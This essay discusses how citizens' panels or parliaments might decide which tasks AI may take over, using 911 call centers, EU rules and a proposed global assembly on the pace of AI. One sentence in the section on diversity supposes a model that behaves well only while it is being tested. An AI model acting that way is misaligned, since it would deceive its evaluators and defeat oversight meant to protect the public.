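# How societies could deliberately decide which tasks may be delegated to AI systems

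## What delegating a task means, and how citizens' panels work

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting it do work or make a decision that a person otherwise would. AI systems now answer telephones, rank job applicants and summarize medical reports, but no society has a settled way of deciding which of these tasks to hand over. One proposal is to ask citizens' panels, which are groups of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Governments have consulted such panels for decades on matters from city planning to abortion.

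Answering emergency calls is an example of a task that a panel on AI would have to consider. In the United States, a call to 911 reaches a local center, where a call-taker finds out where the caller is and what has happened, judges how urgent it is and alerts the police, fire or ambulance service. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centers already use, pilot or evaluate AI, based on a survey of 740 people in emergency communications. But "using AI" covers very different arrangements.

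### Degrees of delegation

At the lightest degree of delegation, the system advises and a person acts. According to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*, Sumter County, Florida, runs every 911 call through a Motorola system that can flag phrases such as "cardiac arrest", so that a dispatcher can send help while a colleague is still talking to the caller.

A system can also draft. Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls* (2026) describes how software from a company called Prepared transcribes each emergency call live in the New York county, while a person takes notes and writes the messages to responders. People may delegate more than they realize when they let a system draft. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked whether the county would act on the transcript or the notes.

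When more is delegated, the system acts once a person has approved. Anoka County, Minnesota, planned an AI assistant that would talk to non-emergency callers by itself, but an employee would review each of those calls before notifying responders, a county official told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*AI Assistants Erica or Eric to Answer Non-emergency Calls in Anoka County*, 2026).

Finally, the system may act alone. Onondaga County's plan sends calls to its ten-digit non-emergency numbers straight to a bot, which transfers the caller to a person if it detects certain emergency words. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months (CBS News, *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, 2026). San Diego County's system only answers the sheriff's non-emergency line, sorts the callers, and transfers them to a dispatcher or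 an outside agency (Figueroa, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, 2026).

New Orleans lets an AI system answer some 911 calls under narrow conditions, which the local 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District, set out in a public notice, *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The system answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 meters of a car crash that has already been reported and that responders know about. It asks whether the caller is calling about that crash. Any answer except yes puts the caller back in the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the system tells them that responders know about the crash, and that anyone who was in it or has more information should stay on the line.

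The agency published this account because the Shreveport Times had run a story headlined "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". The newspaper later revised the story, and *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) gives the conditions in full. A resident who saw only the original headline would have formed an opinion about replacing dispatchers with machines, which the agency was not proposing.

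Deciding whether AI may answer emergency calls means deciding which calls it may take, whether it advises or acts, what sends a caller to a human, and who checks afterwards. A person can consistently welcome AI transcripts of calls but refuse automatic dispatch, or accept a bot for noise complaints provided that it hands over to a human as soon as anyone mentions a weapon.

### Who draws the line today

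Developers, the companies that build AI systems, decide some of what can be delegated before customers do. They train a model to refuse some requests, write terms of use that rule out certain applications, and choose what to sell. Max Keenan, chief executive of Aurelian, which makes call-answering software, told the Cincinnati television station WCPO that "If you call 911 you get a human", and that his product handles only the separate non-emergency line (*Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*). Aurelian works with more than 50 agencies, so its choice about its product helps determine which calls AI answers at all of them.

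Deployers, the organizations that put a system to use, decide again which tasks to delegate when they buy it. Onondaga County paid for its system through the 2026 budget of its emergency communications department, at $350,000 for the first year. Onondaga County's *6.17.25 PS Minutes* (2025) record that elected legislators heard the service described at a committee meeting as one that "sounds like a real person and responds like a real person". In New Orleans, the head of the agency decides. Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, promises not to extend the tool to other kinds of call until the agency can ensure that it works. Dispatchers in some places have objected. Hamilton County, Ohio, put its plan on hold after a letter from their union, and the union in Onondaga County sued in October 2026 to stop the bot from answering certain calls, as Moss (2026) reports in *Dispatchers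 Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*.

Users come to delegate more out of habit, often without noticing. A call-taker who finds the transcript reliable may stop taking careful notes, and a supervisor with a long queue of calls to review may start approving them unread, even though the formal division of tasks has not changed. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) address the same problem in employment. They count a system as making decisions about workers even where a manager formally decides, if the manager relies significantly on its output.

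Legislatures sometimes intervene. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* classifies as "high-risk" any system that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. High-risk systems remain legal, but their developers and deployers take on extra duties, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that show how fine the distinctions are, since two tools that might look much alike on a call-taker's screen can be classified differently. A tool that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, even though it only advises. A tool that transcribes a call on a bad line and picks out relevant keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

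None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

A bill in the US state of Georgia divides the task in another way, by outcome. Its sponsor, a Republican lawmaker and retired surgeon named Kirkpatrick, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, in *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026), that health insurers could use AI all they want to approve claims, but that a human must take part in any denial. This makes some sense, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment.

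### What people say they want to delegate

Researchers began asking the public about this before most of these systems existed. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that four factors explain whether someone would hand a task to a machine:

- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable.
- **Difficulty:** the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how confident the person is that a human can do it.
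- **Risk:** how likely errors are, how much harm they would do, and whether someone must answer for them.
- **Trust:** whether the person believes that the machine is able to do the task and will protect their interests, and whether they need it to explain itself.

To test the framework, the researchers collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and daily life, and surveyed Americans about them on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task on the framework's factors and then chose among four degrees of delegation: no AI, a human who leads with AI help, an AI that leads and asks a human for confirmation, or full automation. Half of the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. The study kept 992 responses, about five per task in each version.

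Respondents most often chose to have a human lead with help from AI. Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each task, and none of the 100 averages favored full automation. Trust was the factor most closely associated with people's preferences. Respondents also tended to be less willing to delegate tasks that need social skills (a correlation of about −0.3) or creativity. Risk showed no statistically significant link to their preferences once the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. That result fits poorly with laws such as the EU's, which sort uses of AI by risk, but five quick answers per task make for a weak test.

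The respondents also disagreed with one another a great deal. On a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else. Two of the most divisive tasks were cleaning one's house and breaking up with one's partner.

The framework is now best read as history, because the survey came three years before ChatGPT. If trust in a machine's ability drives what people will delegate, their answers should change as machines improve. Later work still treats delegation as a matter of degree but surveys different people. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much human involvement they wanted in tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated 844 tasks in total on a five-step scale, and the researchers separately asked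 AI experts what the technology could do.

Surveys of this kind collect private opinions, which may be enough for private tasks, since people who disagree about cleaning can each run their own house as they like. But a county has one emergency line, and its decision about the bot will apply to everyone who calls. An average of five-minute answers from people who haven't heard the evidence or each other's views is a weak basis for that decision. Citizens' panels try to provide both.

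### Four kinds of citizens' panel

Participatory technology assessment is the general name for involving lay people in judging a technology before or while it spreads. Most such assessments use one of four kinds of panel, which differ mainly in size and in what they produce.

A *consensus conference*, a Danish invention, has about 12 to 16 members, who question experts in public and write a joint report. The American political scientist Ned Crosby devised the *citizens' jury* in the 1970s. It has about 12 to 25 members, who hear witnesses over several days and answer a set question, somewhat like a trial jury. A *citizens' assembly* is larger, usually 30 to 200 people, and meets over several weekends before voting on recommendations.

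In a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, organizers survey a random sample of the population. They then give the participants balanced reading, time in small groups and a chance to question experts, and survey them again. The participants don't have to agree. The result is the second set of answers and how much they changed from the first, which suggests what the wider public might think with the same time and information.

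People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes assemblies, an assembly may also be called a jury, a panel or a council, depending on its size and the country. The handbook cites a database of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Academics often call them deliberative mini-publics, because each is meant to be a small version of the population it represents.

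Proposals to use citizens' panels for decisions about digital technology have become fairly specific. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) suggest "consent assemblies", in which a randomly selected group would hear from different parties and decide, for everyone affected, whether a company may process their data. Such an assembly could also attach conditions to its consent, and questions about delegation seem to need this kind of conditional yes. The proposal is a design exercise, with trials left to later research.

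### One panel, step by step

Suppose that a county wants to know how far to let AI into its call center, and commissions a citizens' assembly.

The county, as sponsor, first sets the question, and the wording matters a great deal. "Should AI answer 911?" invites the confusion that the New Orleans headline caused. "Which calls, if any, may an AI system answer without a person listening, and under what conditions?" gives members a question they can break into parts. A sponsor can also rig the outcome through the question, for instance by asking only how to introduce a system it has already bought. Many organizers therefore appoint an advisory group with members from opposing sides to check the question and, later, the evidence.

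The organizers then invite several thousand randomly chosen households, typically by post. Most people ignore the invitation. Those willing to serve fill in a short form with details such as their age, sex and education. The organizers draw the members from this pool by lot, using quotas to keep the panel's make-up close to the county's. They commonly pay members for their time and may cover travel and childcare, since otherwise the panel would lose people who cannot afford to give up a weekend.

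Next, the members learn about the issue by reading a briefing and hearing witnesses, who in this case might include the software company, dispatchers, an emergency doctor, an expert on speech recognition and people who have needed an ambulance. The members ask their own questions and can often request witnesses the organizers had not thought of. In a consensus conference, they also write the questions that the experts must address.

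Between these sessions, members talk in small groups of perhaps six to eight, each with a facilitator who keeps the loudest person from taking over. The groups draft proposals, compare them with other tables' proposals and revise them. Surveys lack this stage, in which a member who arrived with a firm dislike of talking to machines has to explain it to, for example, someone who once waited on hold during a fire.

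The assembly then votes on each recommendation, and some assemblies adopt only those that win a large majority. A consensus conference instead looks for wording that every member can sign, which tends to favor agreement on general principles. Voting leaves a record of which side lost and by how much. That could be useful for decisions about delegation, because a county may want to treat a recommendation with 95% support differently from one that barely passed.

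Last, the sponsor responds to the panel's recommendations. Good practice is to do this publicly, accepting or rejecting each one and giving reasons. Most panels only advise, so the sponsor can reject what they recommend.

### Legitimacy

*Legitimacy* is the quality that gives people who disagree with a decision a good reason to accept it. A legitimate decision can still be wrong, since a fair procedure can produce a mistake. Public acceptance doesn't establish legitimacy either, because people may put up with an arrangement only because they have never heard of it, as is probably true of many callers and the software on their county's phone lines. Tyler notes that speech recognition may fail callers with strong accents. If a panel approves the bot, what reason could the county give such a caller, or a dispatcher who wanted no bot at all, to accept the decision?

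It could mean fair selection, if residents had a comparable chance of a seat and the members resembled the county's population, including callers with strong accents. It could also mean sound judgment, if the members understood the evidence and no witness or facilitator steered them. Neither helps much unless the panel also gave usable answers. To decide whether the bot may take a noise complaint, the county would need a rule about particular calls and degrees of delegation, rather than a general principle such as "Keep humans in control."

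The remaining two tests apply after the panel ends. The first is effect, meaning that the sponsor changes what it does because of what the panel concluded. The second is enforceability. The county's own consent may not be enough for this, because the developer can change how the system behaves with a software update long after the panel has reported and the contract is signed.

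## The case for letting citizens chosen by lot decide

Supporters of citizens' panels think that a lottery can choose decision-makers more fairly than an election or an appointment, and that the people chosen can judge well. They disagree about how much power the panels should have. Richard Sclove, who initiated the first American consensus conference in 1997, wants panels to advise alongside experts. James Fishkin offers his deliberative polls as a guide to informed public opinion. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes furthest, arguing for "citizen rule" in her book *Politics Without Politicians* (2025).

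### Equality

The argument from equality runs as follows:

1. Everyone whom a decision binds has an equal claim to take part in making it.
2. Some decisions take days of study, and a whole population can't spend days on each of them.
3. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, whereas elections favor people with money, confidence and party backing.
4. So a lottery is the fairest way to choose who makes such decisions.

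Sclove (2010) argues in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* that lay people have a democratic right to either participate directly or be effectively represented in decisions about technology. An elected parliament might represent them effectively, so the case for a lottery also depends on how it compares with elections. But the way developers now decide doesn't meet even Sclove's standard, since nobody who calls a county's emergency line had any say in what the developer trained its model to refuse.

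Everyone's chance of being picked is equal, but it can be very small. In a county of 500,000 people, a panel of 100 gives each resident a 1-in-5,000 chance of a seat. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer blindly to the few who were picked.

Fishkin's work suggests that if the panel is a good small copy of the population, its conclusions show what everyone else would have thought after the same learning and discussion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, quote his condition that the panel must resemble the population in its attitudes as well as its demographics. They also point out that the result is a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. The county would be asking a resident who dislikes the bot to accept it because she would probably have approved of it with more time and information. That is a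 real reason to accept the decision, though many people would rather have had a vote.

### Independence

1. People tend to judge less fairly when their income or position depends on the answer.
2. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and developers need sales.
3. Most people whom a lottery picks have no election to win and no product to sell.
4. So a panel chosen by lot will tend to judge more fairly than politicians or developers would.

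In the Denizen podcast *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, Chwalisz says that selection by lot removes many of the incentives that come with elections, including short-term thinking, the need for campaign money and the lobbying that follows from it. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay proposing panels to oversee advanced AI, adds that random selection protects against capture, in which an industry gains control over the people meant to oversee it. That protection matters for AI because many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that sell them.

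The members are independent, but not everyone around them is. The sponsor still sets the question. The organizers choose many of the witnesses, and some organizers make a living from running panels. Members also don't stand for election, so voters cannot punish them for a bad decision.

The newsletter Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* goes further and questions whether disinterested judgment is the right ideal. It argues that democracy in practice is a struggle over power and resources, which people can at best hope to moderate. A related essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, argues that researchers should pay less attention to temporary panels and more to the lasting groups through which people act together. For example, if a panel lets a bot take over some of the dispatchers' work, the dispatchers' union will still exist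 after the panel disbands. The union may have the power to block the plan, and its members' jobs are part of what is at stake.

### Diversity

1. Everyone overlooks things, and people with similar training and similar lives tend to overlook the same things.
2. In a discussion, a member who notices a problem can point it out to the rest.
3. A lottery produces a more varied group than appointment by expertise does.
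4. So a panel chosen by lot can find errors that a group of more able but similar people would miss.

Landemore developed this argument in her book *Democratic Reason* (2012), partly from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, people take turns improving an answer, and the group gets stuck only when none of its members can improve it. The best individual problem-solvers in a large pool tend to think alike, so they get stuck on the same answers. A random group from the same pool can do better, provided that no single person can reliably solve the problem and that, for every imperfect answer, someone in the pool can improve it.

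Arithmetic shows why variety helps. Suppose each of ten members has an 80% chance of overlooking a particular flaw in the county's plan. If they all think alike, the group also has an 80% chance of missing it. If each member's chance of missing it is independent of the others', the chance that all ten miss it falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For real panels, the chance will be somewhere in between.

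Sclove found a lack of variety in the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995. He praises its reports as rigorous but says they often failed to bring out a technology's social and ethical effects, and that the office never found a way to include the informed views of lay people. He argues that panels draw on life experience that expert analysis leaves out or undervalues. On the county's panel, someone who once called for help while hiding from a violent partner might ask what the bot does when a caller can't speak.

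In *The Epistemic Value of Deliberative Democracy* (2021), Jonathan Benson objects that the gains from diversity shrink as problems grow more complex. The same arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the flaw lies in how the developer trained its model, and each of 30 lay members has only a 1% chance of spotting it. Even if they think independently, all 30 will miss it about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). A single specialist with a 30% chance of spotting it would do slightly better.

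Complexity causes a second difficulty, because Hong and Page's model assumes that people recognize a better answer when someone offers it. That is plausible when they are deciding whether a bot may take noise complaints. But when they are deciding whether a safety test would catch a model that behaves well only while being tested, the member with the right answer may fail to convince the others, who might follow someone more confident.

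Supporters can reply that groups of similar experts also struggle with complex problems, and that nobody is asking lay people to find flaws in a model's training. Sclove describes expert and lay assessment as complementary, with experts informing the panel and the panel showing experts what they have missed. A large problem can also be split up. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* outlines how several juries could work in parallel on subjects such as safety, the economy and rights, with another jury to settle conflicts between them.

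This seems to me a good defense of including lay people, but it gives up part of the original claim.

If a panel relies on experts for the technical part of a problem, diversity is a reason for the panel and the experts to work together, but it does not settle who should make the final decision. The case for letting the panel make it depends on what kind of question a society is answering when it limits delegation to AI.

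### Values and acceptable risk

Supporters think where to limit delegation is largely a question of values. Suppose a bot cuts the average wait on a county's non-emergency line from four minutes to twenty seconds, but fails to pass on one real emergency in every 20,000 calls. Engineers can measure both effects, but engineering expertise doesn't settle whether the shorter wait is worth the missed emergencies, or whether it matters that a machine made the mistake.

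Sclove reports that lay people tend to be especially good at expressing ethical concerns and at making and explaining value judgments. He also criticizes the Office of Technology Assessment for sometimes suggesting that policy analysis can be objective, which hid the value judgments in its own work. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. She thinks officials, technical experts and companies should not settle its purpose and limits by themselves. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she wants to ask the public, among other questions, what AI should never be allowed to do.

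Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and a frequent collaborator of Landemore's, sorts AI by what it is for. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for poorly understood kinds of AI should go to safe uses instead. A panel could use a distinction like this, but it would need experts to identify the poorly understood systems.

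Assemblies may also be better suited to acting before and after an emergency than during one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they acted legitimately. Neither job requires the members to make a technical decision in a hurry.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

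On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both companies promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to their systems, much like an employee's. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that the companies could not slow down simply by agreeing to, and that a global citizens' assembly could help. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable systems.)

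Each AI lab fears that its rivals will overtake it, and the United States and China fear the same of each other. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a "stag hunt", a situation named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who expects another to leave will go after a hare. In the AI race, the stag is enough time to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

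Some invented payoffs for one lab make the logic exact:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then has an average payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is greater than two-thirds, so nobody has to force the lab to hold back if something makes it confident enough that its rival will too.

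But this depends on winning the race alone being worth 3, as in the bottom row. If it were worth 5, the lab would do better by racing whatever its rival did, which is a prisoner's dilemma that trust doesn't solve. Landemore and Tang argue that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump appears to disagree. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

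If it is a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang say, the parties need verification and a witness they all find credible. Independent evaluators could begin to provide verification by reporting whether a lab is keeping to its pace. But the labs engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so the reports would give rival labs little reassurance and rival governments even less. Landemore and Tang therefore look to an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both labs and governments.

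As a witness, such an assembly would presumably hear the evaluators' findings and declare publicly whether each party was keeping its promises. To "set the pace", as in the essay's title, the members would also have to judge how much risk is acceptable and what should happen before development speeds up again. The case for a lottery is stronger for judging risk than for witnessing, because ordinary people have no special ability to detect a secret training run and could be no more reliable as witnesses than the evaluators who briefed them. Their independence would also be harder to protect than a county panel's, because some members would go home to countries whose governments could punish them for their votes.

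The assembly would have no power of its own to enter a lab or stop a training run. Landemore acknowledges a similar limit in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which proposes a global "constitution" for AI. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many signatories violate daily, but which has gained influence over decades. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favorable deals on chips, but only the governments and companies competing to develop AI could impose such penalties.

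Events in Washington have since made restraint harder. Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies if they tried to slow development. A 2-point penalty for holding back would reduce the value of mutual restraint in the table from 4 to 2, and a lab would then race even if it trusted its rivals completely. In late September the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a standards body that the labs fund and no public regulator oversees.

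Tang has been less optimistic about voluntary restraint elsewhere. Eight days before the essay appeared, Tang wrote on Facebook that whoever stops first falls behind rivals who face no constraint, as 林 reported in *AI 滅世在即？* (2026) for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Tang compared the problem to the hole in the ozone layer, on which countries moved slowly until they had the 1987 Montreal Protocol. That treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. An assembly could recommend similar penalties, but governments would have to adopt them.

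Public opinion may give an assembly some influence. Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, and they collected the kind of quick answers that Fishkin designed deliberative polls to improve on. An assembly could find out how much slower people want AI to go and what they would give up to slow it down.

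### How to consult the world

Landemore has been working towards a global assembly for some time. Landemore (2023), writing with Andrew Sorota and Tang, called for a global, deliberative approach to governing AI, and in 2024 Landemore supported plans for a permanent global citizens' assembly that would cover AI and climate. By August 2026 she doubted that there was time to begin with one, and *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a plan in three stages:

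- **A consultation through chatbots.** AI companies would use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months.
- **An online deliberation.** People around the world would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
- **Assemblies in person and online.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier results. The United Nations would convene it.

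The chatbot stage is fast, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from independence. It would rely on companies with products to sell, and its participants would be whoever uses those products rather than people chosen by lot. Landemore acknowledges much of this. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She would use several models to expose disagreements and rely on the later stages to correct the draft. The plan is therefore no more legitimate than its slowest stage, which may come after the important decisions. Revel and Pénigaud think AI-made summaries of public opinion can help people understand one another, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions.

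A separate campaign wants to give citizens a regular place in existing international talks. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* says the campaign aims to put community assemblies and global deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. The paper's summary, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, on the Social Science Research Council's site, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people it affects help to shape it.

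One way to organize such a track, listed in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is through a network of partners who hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the results in a global report. Another is for an expert group to commission work from existing panels, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly to consider the environmental effects of AI. The local dialogues look more useful for decisions about delegation, because a county or a hospital could act on the conclusions of its own dialogue without waiting for an international agreement. In September 2026 the campaign was still designing a toolkit for running such dialogues.

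## The case for leaving the decision to elected parliaments

Defenders of parliaments argue that because a law binds even the people who disagree with it, only a body that all citizens authorize, and can later remove, may make one. For example, a resident of Onondaga County who dislikes the bot on the county's non-emergency lines can vote against the county's legislators at the next election, but she could not vote out a citizens' panel, which disbands after its last session.

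Elections are supposed to keep lawmakers in line with voters' views. Voters choose candidates who seem to share their views, whereas nobody chooses panel members for theirs. Candidates also know that they may lose their seats if they stray too far from what voters want. In addition, a parliament has an opposition with strong reason to find fault with a bill, and the next parliament can repeal whatever this one passes.

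People may also be more willing to accept decisions made by a parliament. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that rules for AI should come from institutions that a country already treats as authoritative, so that people can see who wrote them. Companies can imitate such institutions, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. In Abiri's view, the board can improve how Meta makes those decisions but can't justify Meta making them in the first place. People might also doubt a citizens' panel's right to decide in a country that had never held one, though that doubt could fade as they got used to panels.

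### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that panels demand blind deference. She makes her case most fully in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), but she had already given the core of it in an essay, *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017). There she observes that panels appeal to people because they seem to combine a filter with a mirror. The filter is the learning and discussion that turn quick opinions into considered ones, and the mirror is the panel's resemblance to the population. She argues that neither can justify giving a panel the final say, and that they undermine each other.

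If people should obey the panel because the filter makes its judgments better, it is hard to see why the panel should resemble the population. Experts might judge better still, and so might a panel that included knowledgeable foreigners or excluded anyone with a bias, as trial juries do. The same argument would also count against elections, because it implies that the unfiltered opinions of ordinary people deserve no hearing.

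A panel's authority might instead come from its resemblance to the public, so that people should obey it because its members are like them. Lafont accepts this resemblance in a weak sense, since the members are ordinary people with no hidden agenda. But if the public is divided, a representative panel will be divided too. The members who lose a vote have heard the same evidence as those who win, so a resident who wasn't on the panel can't assume that she would have sided with the majority.

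Deliberation makes the members of a citizens' assembly less representative of the public. At first they think much as the public does, but by the end many have changed their minds, which is the purpose of the exercise, and they have become more like experts than like their neighbors. If they then claim to speak for the people, Lafont calls it usurpation, which is harder to spot because the members did resemble everyone else when they began.

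*Democracy without Shortcuts* (Vrydagh, 2020) summarizes a special issue of the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy* in which ten scholars responded to the book. Lafont's reply to them, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), defines the central term, blind deference. A person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect that the decision will match the one she would have made herself with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who knows nothing about speech recognition is not deferring blindly if she follows an organization that shares her values.

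The other side could use this definition to defend the panel. Suppose the county's panel is a representative sample of residents and votes 65 to 35 to let the bot take noise complaints. About 65% of residents would then have agreed after the same sessions. A resident with no idea how her views compare with other people's has about a 65% chance of being in that group, which gives her some reason to expect that the panel decided as she would have.

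Lafont comes close to conceding the point. The political theorist Robert Goodin raised with her the case of a citizen who accepts a 1969 proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. She agrees that this citizen doesn't defer blindly. Yet she also maintains that people outside a panel have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does. It is hard to see how both claims can be right for a citizen who doesn't know her own position on the issue.

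The objection applies again when people can guess which side they would have taken. Suppose a tenth of residents have an accent that the software handles badly, and only 20% of them would have approved the bot after deliberating, against 70% of everyone else. The panel still votes 65% in favor, because 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 70 = 65. But there is an 80% chance that a resident with such an accent would have been on the losing side, and she can probably guess this.

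In a survey that Lafont discusses, James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that respondents were more willing to accept an assembly's decision when they saw its members as like themselves. Respondents also wanted enough members who shared the trait that mattered for the issue.

### Do parliaments pass the same test?

Lawmakers also learn things their voters don't know, and a vote in parliament has a losing side too. Voters' power to remove lawmakers doesn't settle the matter either. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge suggested that deference isn't blind as long as citizens authorize a body and can revoke its authority. Lafont replied that by this standard people could live in a democracy under a dictator, provided they could dismiss him later.

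She values elections because they let people choose representatives who are likely to decide as they would. So far, elections do this poorly for AI. Someone who votes for a party because of its tax policy has little idea how it would vote on AI in emergency call centers. Voters do have other protections. They can go to court to challenge a decision that affects basic rights, and even if they lose, the court has to give reasons that they can dispute later. A panel's decision could be open to the same challenge, but only if a legislature or court gave people that right.

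### Panels that advise, propose or share power

One reply to Lafont is that voters can treat the panel as a trusted adviser. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012 that citizens without the time to study an issue could follow a panel's recommendation when they vote. Lafont objects that this would inflate support for a proposal. A proposal that would have won 65% of the vote might win 80% because passive voters copied the panel, and its opponents would then seem to face a consensus that doesn't exist.

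She does not object to an adviser who gives reasons. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest that people look further into the arguments when a panel contradicts them, when they are undecided, or when the panel is split, say 52 to 48. She accepts this because people who weigh the reasons are making up their own minds. Her view also allows panels to advise parliaments, which is how they have mostly worked. Simon Joss found that they aid parliaments rather than replace them.

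Another reply is to put the panel's proposal to a referendum, so that everyone has the final say. But voters who never hear the panel's reasons will either decide on the same quick opinions that the panel was meant to improve or defer blindly to its verdict. A referendum therefore answers the objection only if the reasons reach the voters. Referendums are also slow and expensive. A country might hold one on whether machines may ever make certain life-and-death decisions, but it could hardly hold one on each kind of call that a bot might answer.

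Some supporters of selection by lot would let the panel keep its power but add a check on it. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), on a blog about government by lottery, proposes pairing any lawmaking chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could examine each bill before it became law. People who deferred to the panel would then be better informed, and if the elected chamber could block a bill, voters would keep some control over the result. But the panel would then no longer decide alone, which is most of what Lafont asked for.

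James Fishkin replies that it would be best for the whole population to deliberate, but that this is out of reach, so panels with real influence are the next best thing. Lafont answers that people don't come closer to governing themselves by letting a few people decide and then obeying them.

She also thinks decisions made this way don't last. The philosopher Philip Pettit wanted a commission, partly representative of the public, to oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit a single horrific crime to demand harsher punishments. Lafont replies that only an informed public resists such campaigns. Most Europeans reject the death penalty as a settled matter, so one terrible murder is unlikely to bring it back. By the same reasoning, a panel might approve the county's bot for good reasons, but residents who never heard those reasons could turn against it after the first missed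 emergency.

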